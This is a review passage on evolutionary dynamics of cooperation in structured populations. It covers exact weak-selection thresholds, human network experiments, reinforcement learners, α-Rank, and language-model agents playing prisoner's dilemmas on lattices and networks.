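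Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, derived exact conditions for cooperation in changing games on any network. They found that such changes favour cooperation in donation games but not in two-player public goods games or snowdrift games. The payoffs suggest that this is because a smaller b₂ reduces only what a defector takes from a cooperator in the donation game. In the other two games, a lone cooperator also loses from a smaller b₂ because it shares in the benefit it produces.

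Games can also change for outside reasons, such as the seasons. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the pair approximation to show that only the average payoffs then matter. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing any fraction of the donation games on a star with snowdrift games, however small, makes the threshold finite. In a well-mixed population of 100, selection can favour cooperation as long as fewer than 98.5% of games are donation games, though the required b/c becomes very large near that limit. This improvement comes from the snowdrift game, in which a lone cooperator benefits from its own effort, rather than from the network.

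### What remains out of reach

These exact conditions hold only when selection is weak. Allen and colleagues tested how weak it must be by simulating 500,000 introductions of a cooperator for each setting on networks of 100 players. The predicted thresholds remained accurate when cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5%. But the theory predicts which strategy eventually takes over, so it cannot describe the lasting coexistence that lattice simulations show when payoffs strongly affect copying. Allen and Nowak report that a higher mutation rate raised the benefit that cooperation required in every family of networks examined, because mutation breaks up clusters.

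Without weak selection, an exact calculation must track every possible arrangement of strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics of mutants that modify population structure* notes that the number of equations then generally grows exponentially with population size. A network of 100 players has 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10³⁰.

This problem probably has no general shortcut. In 2015, Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak proved in *Computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* that no simple formula can give the fixation probability on a network when fitness depends on the other players' strategies. In a technical report, *The complexity of evolutionary games on graphs* (2015), they considered whether a newcomer's strategy has any chance of taking over, and roughly how large that chance is.

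Both questions are PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. If residents never reproduce, deciding whether takeover is possible is still NP-complete, so a fast method for all networks would exist only if P = NP. Estimating the chance of takeover remains PSPACE-complete even when every player's fitness is positive, so the difficulty does not come from players who cannot reproduce. These are worst-case results, so exact solutions are still possible on special networks such as stars.

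Under weak selection the calculation is feasible, but it is still slow for large networks. A network of 100 players has 4,950 pairs, and one of 5,000 has about 12.5 million. Solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes a number of steps proportional to N⁶, so doubling the population multiplies the work by 64. Approximate solvers are much faster on networks with few links. Allen and colleagues ran one on a 2011 laptop, and it took 12 seconds for 1,000 players with an average degree of 4 and two minutes for 2,000. The Framingham network took about three and a half hours on a computing cluster.

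According to Wang and colleagues, the largest population in the published exact calculations is about 5,000, and an ordinary laptop lacks the memory to do such calculations for around 1,000 players. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that theory and simulation complement each other. Theory can now be used to identify which models have exact solutions, but it relies on statistics of small neighbourhoods and does not capture patterns that span the whole population or develop over long periods.

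## Experiments with people on networks, from 2010

Most of the models above assume that players copy neighbours who earn more. From 2010, several teams tested this assumption with people who played for real money and could change their choices however they liked. In each round, a player makes one choice that applies to all neighbours, then usually sees what each neighbour chose and earned. The standard control reshuffles everyone's neighbours after every round, which keeps the number of partners the same but stops clusters from lasting.

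### Two lattices

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 biology students into groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges, so everyone had four neighbours. When two cooperators met, each earned 30 cents, and when two defectors met, each earned 10 cents. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator earned nothing.

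Participants in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while those in ten other groups had theirs reshuffled. Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with reshuffled ones, then declined in both cases, with no significant difference between them. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

A commentary, *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), suggested that 25 rounds might be too few. In its simulations with self-play, average payoffs dropped at first and recovered only after about 40 rounds, so it recommended at least 60 rounds.

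Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, ran a longer experiment on a larger lattice. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each, as in Nowak and May's model. The game was a weak prisoner's dilemma that paid 7 cents for mutual cooperation and 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator, so T was about 1.43. The same students played three times:

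- With fixed neighbours for 47 rounds, cooperation started above 50% and levelled off after about 25 rounds.
- With reshuffled neighbours for 60 rounds, it fluctuated around 20% from the start.
- With fixed neighbours in new positions for 58 rounds, it started at 32% and soon fell to about the same level as in the other two parts.

Cooperation did not recover in the extra rounds. When the team simulated imitation of the best on the same lattice with the same payoffs, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting pattern, and never near the students' 20%.

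### A lattice and a network with hubs

For *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where most players had few neighbours but some had up to 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the Madrid experiment. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 with reshuffled ones.

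On both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then drifted towards 30%. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who repeated the experiment with language models, give the students' averages over all rounds:

| Network | Fixed neighbours | Reshuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% |
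| Unequal network | 40.5% | 32.2% |

On both networks, cooperation was about eight percentage points higher with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones. But the reshuffled rounds always came second, after the students had seen cooperation decline, so their experience may explain the gap. Traulsen and colleagues used separate groups for the two conditions and found no such gap.

The experiment is a weaker test of the theory of hubs than it seems. To hide how many neighbours each player had, the screen showed neighbours' earnings per link, scaled to the viewer's own number of links. A hub therefore looked no richer than a two-neighbour player with the same earnings per link. In Santos and Pacheco's simulations, hubs were influential because their total payoffs were large. The students could not see total payoffs, so even those who copied high earners would have had no special reason to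 copy a hub.

### How people choose their next move

The students' choices depended on how many neighbours had cooperated and on their own previous move. Grujić and colleagues had found this pattern in Madrid and called it moody conditional cooperation. The table gives the chance of cooperating in the next round, calculated from straight lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to the lattice data.

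| Player's last move | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Defected | 35% | 20% |

The largest difference in earnings that a student could see did not predict the next move. (The computer made about 10% of the choices, for students who ran out of time, and usually repeated their last move. This could exaggerate the effect of a player's own last move, but the same pattern appeared in Madrid, where the computer seldom stepped in.)

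Under this rule, clusters of cooperators neither last nor spread. In the copying models, a defector at the edge of a cluster switches to cooperation after seeing a cooperator who earns more. Here, a defector's chance of cooperating falls from 31% with one cooperating neighbour to 24% with three. Even a cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate defects in the next round 42% of the time. A hub has no special influence, because it counts the same as any other neighbour.

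The rule also gives the overall level of cooperation without any information about the network. If a share x of players cooperates and everyone's neighbours are typical of the population, the share in the next round is

x(0.457 + 0.122x) + (1 − x)(0.350 − 0.149x)

This equals x when x is 0.37, close to the 36.8% on the lattice. That agreement is expected because the numbers come from the same data, but the formula includes neither the degree nor the arrangement of the links. Clustering would change little, because if the share of cooperating neighbours were ten percentage points higher around cooperators than on average, their chance of cooperating again would rise by only 1.2 points.

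*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted the result by simulating the behaviour seen in Madrid. In a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, the network neither helped nor hurt cooperation. The model did not predict the slow decline in the later rounds, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to conditional cooperators gradually becoming defectors.

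The averages hide large differences between people. In the last part of the Madrid experiment, 91 of the 169 students were conditional cooperators, 69 defected always or mostly, and nine cooperated always or mostly. The three groups earned about the same on average, so none had a reason to change. A simulation in which everyone followed the average rule reproduced the level of cooperation but not the wide spread of earnings.

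It is less clear whether conditional cooperators are rewarding particular partners. In Madrid, the pattern changed when neighbours were new each round. Students who had just cooperated then became less likely to do so again as more of their neighbours cooperated. This makes sense if students with fixed neighbours were reciprocating, since reciprocating is pointless with strangers. But in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data from the 400 biology students and found the moody pattern with both fixed and reshuffled neighbours.

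### Whether people copy high earners

In the first rounds of Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, 62% of choices matched what a player who imitates the best would do. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, still cite this as the share of choices that imitation can explain, which overstates the role of imitation. The 2012 reanalysis showed that defection almost always paid best in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be copying the best.

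To allow for this, researchers moved the players to random positions in the data while keeping each player's sequence of choices. The real data contained only slightly more apparent imitation than the scrambled data, and the difference was statistically significant among the 400 biology students but not in Madrid. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) covers three lattice experiments. It reports no significant evidence for imitation of the best or pairwise comparison, but finds support for moody conditional cooperation in all three.

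In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested imitation more directly by hiding the neighbours' earnings from some players. Their 144 participants played 50 rounds in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice. Five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and four saw only the choices. In both conditions, cooperation fell from 50% to about 30% within about ten rounds.

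The players did respond to earnings when they could see them. According to the fitted model, a ten-point difference in the neighbours' favour raised the odds that a player would change its move by about 30% when earnings were hidden and 90% when they were visible. The analysis overstates the certainty of this result because it treats each person's 50 decisions as independent. Grujić and Lenaerts note that players may have reacted emotionally to earning less, rather than deliberately copying success. Visible earnings slightly reduced cooperation, because defectors usually earned more.

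Two other models can also produce the students' behaviour, and neither requires players to copy high earners. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compares several ways conditional cooperators might adjust their rule over time. Only reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has worked for them, reproduced all the experimental results. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) models the students in Aragón as weighing their own gain against conformity.

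### Stable cooperation on rings

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued that most earlier experiments had used games in which theory predicts cooperation to fail. They tested the b/c > k rule on rings, where each player could pay 10 units per neighbour to give every neighbour b units.

In their first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with b/c = 6 and two neighbours each. With fixed neighbours, cooperation stayed high and showed no significant decline. With reshuffled neighbours it fell, and the difference between the two conditions was significant in the second half of the game (p = 0.039).

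In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. It combined b/c ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with k = 2, 4 and 6 neighbours. In the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, cooperation levelled off in the second half, at 45% to 60% according to Grujić and Lenaerts. In the other six it kept falling. Reshuffling the neighbours made cooperation decline even when b/c exceeded k.

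Clusters of cooperators also formed only when b/c exceeded k, and in those cases defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. Since b/c was higher on average in the successful combinations, Rand and colleagues checked whether a high ratio alone could explain the result. After they controlled for b/c, the difference in final cooperation was smaller but still significant (p = 0.047).

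### What could reconcile the results

Group size explains part of the disagreement. The b/c > k rule is for large populations, and the exact threshold under death-birth updating can be much higher in small groups. The table applies the exact threshold to each experiment. For the weak prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7 and 10, the equivalent of b/c, derived from the structure coefficient, is 17/3, or about 5.67.

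| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Exact threshold | Stable, high cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, students | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | Yes |
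| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | No |

Grujić and Lenaerts chose a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5 because it exceeded the number of neighbours each player had, which was four. When cooperation fell, they suggested that the rule might need revision. But the exact threshold with 16 players is 7, so their result agrees with the theory. The rule also predicts that cooperation would fail in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, where each player had five neighbours and b/c was effectively 2.67 by Rand and colleagues' calculation. That study found that cooperation did not spread between neighbours.

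The large lattice in Aragón remains an exception. Rand and colleagues point out that it was a single run, and suggest that teenagers may experiment more than older players. Random switching breaks up clusters, and they calculate that a 5.1% switching rate raises the threshold with four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected at that rate in their successful online groups, and at 14.1% in the unsuccessful ones. The rate was 28% in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, and the fitted line for the Aragón lattice gives 42%. At such rates, the threshold could well be above 5.67. However, frequent switching may be a result of failing cooperation as well as a cause, since people have less reason to switch when their neighbourhood pays well.

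Rand and colleagues' results also do not show that their players copied successful neighbours. When b exceeds kc, a single cooperating neighbour repays the full cost of cooperating. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it, or who expect neighbours to return the favour, could therefore fit the b > kc rule without comparing earnings. The results also match the theory only under death-birth updating. If players also weighed their own success, as under the imitation rule, the exact threshold for the Yale groups would be above 11, and cooperation should have failed there too.

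### When people choose their partners

The evidence is more consistent when players can change their links. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) used a b/c ratio of 2 and an average of 3.25 neighbours, so the rule for fixed networks predicts that cooperation will fail. It did fail on fixed networks, and also when players could change their links only occasionally, but it stayed high when they could change them often. Players tended to cut links to defectors and form new ones with cooperators, so defectors lost partners. As in the models of fast relinking, links had to change quickly enough relative to behaviour for cooperation to last.

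Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that players responded less to their neighbours' cooperation in changing networks than in fixed ones, though selfishness still spread. They suggest that a player surrounded by defectors may start cooperating to attract better partners, while cooperators still retaliate against selfish neighbours even when this lowers their own payoff.

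Partner choice depends on knowing how potential partners behave. In the *Know Thy Neighbor* experiment, charging players for information about others could reduce cooperation. Partner choice does not require anyone to copy high earners, so it can support cooperation among people who ignore their neighbours' earnings, as the students in Aragón seemed to do.

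## Reinforcement learners and language models on networks, 2019 to 2026

In reinforcement learning, each player learns from what its own actions have earned and needs no information about anyone else's payoff. It can therefore describe players who ignore what their neighbours earn, which models built on copying cannot. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, used a simple version called the Bush–Mosteller model, in which a player becomes more likely to repeat an action that turned out well. The model approximately reproduced which combinations of b/c and degree let a fixed network help human cooperation. Most of the newer work uses Q-learning, which also takes later rounds into account.

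### One learning step

A Q-learner has a table with one row for each situation, or state, that it can tell apart and one column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total payoff that will follow from taking action a in state s, with later payoffs counting for less. After each round, the player updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + γ × highest Q in the next state]

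The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. In most rounds the player takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it explores by choosing at random.

Suppose a player on a square lattice plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.4, and its state is simply its own last move. It cooperated last time, and its table gives 5 for cooperating again and 4 for defecting. It cooperates, two of its four neighbours do too, and it earns 2. With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8, the entry for cooperating becomes

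0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (2 + 0.8 × 5) = 5.75

With α = 0.1, the same round would raise it only to 5.1.

If the player had defected, it would have earned 2.8 from the same neighbours. When its neighbours' moves don't depend on its own, defecting earns 0.4 more per cooperating neighbour, wherever the player is in the network. So a cluster's success gives a Q-learner no more reason to cooperate than it gives a best-response player. A fixed network can therefore help Q-learners cooperate only if defecting now makes their neighbours less cooperative later and the learners can detect this.

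How reinforcement learners behave depends partly on what they observe. Zheng and colleagues note that early models usually gave players only their own last move as the state, which gives too little information about their surroundings. Later models added the number of cooperating neighbours, or just whether cooperators outnumber defectors. Too much detail is also a problem, because it creates more states and a player learns about a state only by visiting it.

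### Memory and a long horizon

The clearest result about learning itself comes from a game with no network. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ding and colleagues in which two Q-learners repeatedly played a game equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 6. Cooperation was high when α was small and γ was large, so that players retained old experience and gave weight to the future. It survived at a lower level when both were small. When α was large, so that players forgot quickly, defection generally took over.

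The cooperating pairs used a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating a move that earned a high payoff and changing one that did not. A player who defects against a partner following this rule gains c in that round. The partner then switches to defection, so both earn nothing in the next round, and the defector loses the b − c it would have earned from continued cooperation. Both then return to cooperation. With b = 6 and c = 1, cooperating is the better choice for any γ above 0.2, though the learners still have to discover this by trial and error.

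On a lattice, a player usually makes one move that applies to all four neighbours, so it cannot punish a defector without also hurting the cooperators around it. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report that slow learning and a long horizon help cooperation in lattice models too. In one model that used neural networks instead of tables, raising γ expanded the clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated, and the temptation to defect made little difference.

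### What the lattice contributes

Wang, Shi and Zhou (2025) found, according to Zheng and colleagues, that local structure supports cooperation among reinforcement learners only if players interact and learn within overlapping local neighbourhoods. The evidence on overlap is mixed for players who copy others. Allen and Nowak's exact results for death-birth updating also favour overlap, but *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) found the opposite in a lattice model where some players could learn from beyond their immediate neighbours.

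Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, studied players on a 100 × 100 square lattice with no added incentives. Each player knew only its own last move and payoff, and learned with a learning rate α = 0.75, discount factor γ = 0.8 and exploration rate ε = 0.02. When every site was occupied, cooperation was low but survived at every temptation payoff T between 1 and 2. Under the Fermi rule, cooperators die out once T exceeds a threshold of about 1.08 or lower.

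Mangold and colleagues suggest that players learn that nobody earns anything if everyone defects. A simpler explanation is that in the weak prisoner's dilemma, a player surrounded by defectors earns zero whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer defection. In a donation game, cooperating with defectors would lower its payoff by c per neighbour, so the result might not hold.

Leaving sites empty raised cooperation by isolating players, not by protecting clusters. When only a tenth of the sites are occupied, about 66% of players have no neighbours. They earn nothing from either action and choose at random, so about half of them cooperate. Letting players move to a neighbouring empty site had little effect. At T = 1.4, cooperation stayed within a narrow range and was lowest when attempts to move rarely succeeded.

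The spatial effects seen in earlier models returned when Mangold and colleagues reintroduced copying. Their players chose between "copy the best neighbour" and "move" instead of "cooperate" and "defect", and so learned when to copy. At T = 1.4 and ε = 0.15, cooperation disappeared at almost all densities and speeds of movement. It survived when players moved slowly at a density near 0.593, where occupied sites first link up across the whole lattice. Slow players there formed clusters of cooperators, most of whom had learned to copy, while most defectors had learned to move. Fast-moving defectors broke up such clusters.

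A third action, "persist", made a player keep both its strategy and its position. With this action available, cooperation survived at somewhat lower densities, where it had previously died out. The persisters surrounded the copiers and kept them from seeing successful defectors, and they earned more than they would have outside the cluster.

### When the reward changes

Many models with high cooperation among learners also change what the learners are trying to maximise, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the new reward for an effect of the lattice.

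In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained neural-network players on a 200 × 200 lattice, where each player takes part in five overlapping public goods games of five players. A contributor puts 1 into each game and gets r/5 of it back, so contributing raises a player's own payoff only when r is above 5. With the ordinary payoffs, all 50 runs ended in full defection at every r tested below 5 and in full cooperation at every r tested above it. At exactly 5, an average of 42.5% of players cooperated. The learners behaved as selfish players would without any network, even though their discount factor γ was 0.99. Players that copy others can sustain cooperation at lower r. In Takiguchi and Nemoto's low-noise simulations, the boundary between defection and cooperation was near r = 4.

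Yang and colleagues then added a reward of 3/4 for each cooperator in a player's own group, including the player itself. Contributing therefore brings the player an extra 0.75 and gives a net gain when r is above 4.25. Full cooperation appeared above r = 4.4. The change in the reward accounts for nearly all of the shift in this threshold.

Zheng and colleagues review a study in which Q-learning players who could compare the numbers of cooperators and defectors around them began to cooperate at a substantially lower r than players using the Fermi rule. Letting players opt out of the game lowered the threshold further. The learning method and the information players receive can therefore matter as much as the lattice.

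Reputation can enter the reward as well. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, a player's reputation, between 0 and 1, rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. If w is the average reputation of a player's neighbours, its reward is

(1 − w) × own payoff + w × neighbours' average payoff

The game is equivalent to a donation game in which b − c is always 1. Each player on a 100 × 100 lattice observed how many of the five players in its neighbourhood, itself included, cooperated. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, all players ended up cooperating when b/c was at least 3.4. Near b/c = 3.1, some runs ended in full defection and others with about 80% cooperation.

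Zhao and colleagues' own approximation shows that reputation changes which action brings the larger reward, although they argue that it works here by changing how players use social information and not as a direct incentive. Payoffs are averages over four games, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises each neighbour's by b/4. This changes the player's reward by wb/4 − (1 − w)c, which is positive when w is above 4/(4 + b/c), or 0.54 at b/c = 3.4. Once the neighbours' average reputation exceeds this threshold, cooperating brings a larger immediate reward, and the learners no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

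The lattice still matters in this model because clusters of cooperators create neighbourhoods where reputation is high. Large enough clusters grow, while smaller ones may vanish. In runs that collapsed, players rarely saw three or more cooperators, so their table entries for those cases stayed close to the random starting values and they never learned to return cooperation. Close to the threshold, successful runs first fell to almost complete defection and recovered only after about 100,000 rounds. The human experiments lasted 60 rounds or fewer per condition, so this path to cooperation is too slow to explain their results.

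Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, let reputation affect exploration too. Players explored more when their reputation was worse than their neighbours' and less when it was better, which raised cooperation on a 200 × 200 lattice. Cooperation also rose when cooperators with a poor reputation gained more reputation and defectors with a good one lost more. The exploration and reputation rules had a stronger effect together than either had alone.

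The reward also included reputation, with an adjustable weight. At intermediate weights, cooperators and defectors settled into a chessboard pattern. In a perfect chessboard, every cooperator has four defecting neighbours and earns nothing from the game, while every defector earns 4T. The reputation reward keeps these cooperators cooperating, whereas in network reciprocity cooperators survive by clustering together.

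### Ranking trained agents by who takes over

Evolutionary models also serve as a way to compare agents that have already been trained. If agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, their average scores say little about which is best. *α-Rank* (2019) therefore treats the agents as strategies that compete in a Moran-type process:

1. All m players in a population use the same agent, until one of them switches to another.
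2. The newcomer's agent takes over with probability (1 − e^(−sd))/(1 − e^(−msd)), where d is its payoff lead over the residents and s is the selection intensity (the α in the method's name). If d is zero, the probability is 1/m.
3. These probabilities define a random walk from agent to agent. An agent's score is the share of time that the walk spends on it in the long run.

With 50 players and s = 1, a newcomer that earns 0.1 more than the residents has a 9.6% chance of taking over, and one that earns 0.1 less has about a 0.07% chance. If these are the only two agents, the walk spends more than 99% of its time at the better one. With s = 0.01, it spends only 51% of its time there, so s determines how strongly the ranking favors the better agent. As s becomes very large, the walk ends up in a group of agents that it cannot leave, such as the three in the cycle.

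When a game has several roles, each role has its own population, and the walk moves between combinations of agents. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies this version of the method to games whose situation changes during play.

The takeover formula in *α-Rank* assumes a well-mixed population, which matters if agents will keep meeting the same few partners. In the donation game, a defector always earns more than a cooperator it meets, so *α-Rank* places defection first however large b/c is. But on a large lattice with four neighbours, death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation is more likely than defection to take over when b/c exceeds about 4. The method also models only one newcomer at a time, so it cannot represent two agents coexisting. A version for networks would need fixation probabilities on graphs, which are hard to calculate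 when selection is strong.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* trained 49 Q-learners alongside 49 "mentors" with fixed strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Zheng and colleagues report that the training produced a new strategy with a two-round memory, which beat most known strategies one-on-one and also dominated evolving populations.

*Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (2021) placed learning agents on a network. The agents sat along a production line, and units reached an agent only if all the processing centres upstream were working. Agents could earn rewards by processing units or spend time repairing a centre, including another agent's. They learned to process first and to repair later. The third and fourth agents ended up repairing each other's centres, each only as long as the other did the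 same. Their cooperation came from reciprocity and did not require either agent to copy a successful neighbour.

### Language models in the students' places

Language models already have tendencies from training when they start the game, and they receive its rules as text. In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced the students in the Aragón experiment with language models, using the same payoffs and networks. The control also used the same sequence of reshuffled neighbours. In each round, agents received their neighbours' choices and earnings from the previous round. The prompts called the two moves "green" and "brown" to reduce the chance that a model would recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

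The team first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice. The models' cooperation levels varied widely, and versions altered to weaken their safety training behaved differently from the originals. Llama 4 came closest to the students, so the team used it for the rest of the study. Its average agreement with the students on the lattice is therefore partly due to this selection.

The table shows the average cooperation rate and, in brackets, the standard deviation between players in percentage points.

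| Network | Students | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Lattice, reshuffled neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Unequal network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Unequal network, reshuffled neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

As with the students, cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, and it was not much higher on the network with hubs than on the lattice. But fixed neighbours were associated with more cooperation among the students on both networks, and among the agents only on the lattice.

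The agents on the lattice were also too much alike. Their cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and chance alone would produce 6.4 if each agent cooperated independently with a probability of 29.1% in each of 51 rounds. All the agents ran the same model, so lasting differences could come only from their positions and what happened to them there. Replacing a fifth of them with players who chose at random brought the distribution closer to the students', but a population in which everyone cooperated at random at the students' average rate was almost as close.

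The students and agents also made decisions differently. Students who had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, whereas agents on the lattice became more likely to. After cooperating, the agents' chance of cooperating again differed from the students' by an average of 39 percentage points. Adding random players reduced this difference to 25 points. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce a group's average behaviour without reproducing how its members decide. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the models of late 2026 may behave differently.

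*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) is a counterpart to Rand and colleagues' ring experiments and used the same nine combinations of degree (k) and b/c ratio. Cooperation among people had held up when b/c exceeded k, but the fixed network did not stabilise cooperation among the language models.

### Personalities, shortcuts and hubs

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave each of 50 agents one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Most runs used a Llama model with three billion parameters. The payoffs were R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and agents could choose a different move for each neighbour. In games between two agents, the "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and the "thinking" types 22%, so the personality prompt largely determined who cooperated.

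The next table gives the share of links on which both agents cooperated over 20 rounds.

| Network | Mutual cooperation | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours each | 47.8% | 0.09 |
| Small-world, 10% rewired | 45.6% | 0.34 |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 0.26 |
| Small-world, 50% rewired | 36.7% | 0.14 |

Qiu argues that tightly clustered neighbourhoods protect cooperators and that long-distance shortcuts expose them to defectors. The regular network doesn't fit this argument, because it had the most cooperation but the fewest triangles. Its clustering coefficient is what one would expect of a random regular graph. The other three networks do fit, but three networks of 50 agents are weak evidence. Qiu reports that shortcuts also reduced cooperation in tests with other models and in tests with up to 300 agents.

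Hubs had a larger effect. Mutual cooperation was 67.5% when the five best-connected agents on the scale-free network had a sociable, feeling personality, 28.0% when they had a commanding, thinking one, and 43.8% when personalities were random. This mechanism differs from Santos and Pacheco's, in which a cooperating hub earns more than others and its neighbours copy it. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a hub that defects rules out mutual cooperation on all of its many links.

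In other tests, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% when the agents had no summary of how their neighbours had behaved. Removing the record of past rounds with a particular partner made hardly any difference. The agents therefore seem to have followed the local norm and made little use of the partner-by-partner reciprocity that the 2021 production-line agents learned.

Language models may copy more readily when nobody's interests conflict. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups searched a grid for high payoffs and could see what their network neighbours had found. The agents copied neighbours much more often than people had in the same task, and their searches ended up far less varied. As in the human groups, networks with shorter paths could raise the total payoff over the whole game, but they made no difference to the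 agents' payoff in the final round. Agents with the default prompt nearly always started at the centre of the grid, and the network had no effect for them. Adding one sentence to the prompt about how to start changed the group's payoff more than three times as much as the choice of network did.

### Which predictions carry over

Network shape seems to matter less for Q-learners than for copiers. *Learning and Innovative Elements of Strategy Adoption Rules Expand Cooperative Network Topologies* (2008) compared small-world and scale-free networks. When players copied the best neighbour, cooperation depended heavily on the network and fell quickly as T rose. Cooperation was much steadier among Q-learners, partly because they could return to it after it had died out.

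In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied populations that mix reinforcement learners with players who copy others. They found that learners reduced cooperation when the dilemma was mild and increased it when the dilemma was severe. This is probably because learners keep trying both moves, so some defect when copiers would all cooperate, and some cooperate when copiers would all defect.

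Learning also changes how movement affects species' survival in rock-paper-scissors. In Reichenbach and colleagues' model, species die out when mobility exceeds a threshold. *Species coexistence in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2025) let individuals learn when to move, with one Q-table per species and rewards for surviving and catching prey. Zheng and colleagues report that extinction became rare even at high mobility. Individuals learned to flee predators and stay near prey, which suppressed the spirals and dampened the swings in abundance. The original threshold therefore applies to random movement but not to animals that choose where to go.

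The table compares four predictions from the copying models with the evidence on learners and language models.

| Prediction for copiers | Reinforcement learners | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of cooperators sustain one another | Depends on what players observe; strongest when they also copy or receive altered rewards | Inconsistent |
| Cooperation succeeds when b/c exceeds k | Approximate agreement with human results in the Bush–Mosteller model | Fails on rings |
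| Hubs that earn more spread cooperation | Little difference between scale-free and small-world networks | No clear advantage; a hub's prompted personality matters |
| Too much movement ends rock-paper-scissors coexistence | Fails when individuals learn where to move | Untested |

Several of the most precise predictions remain untested for both groups, including the best level of noise on lattices without triangles, the advantage of overlapping triangles when noise is low, and the exact thresholds from coalescence times. Testing the thresholds would require networks with the same average degree but different values of (b/c)*, such as two stars joined at their hubs and a random graph of the same size.
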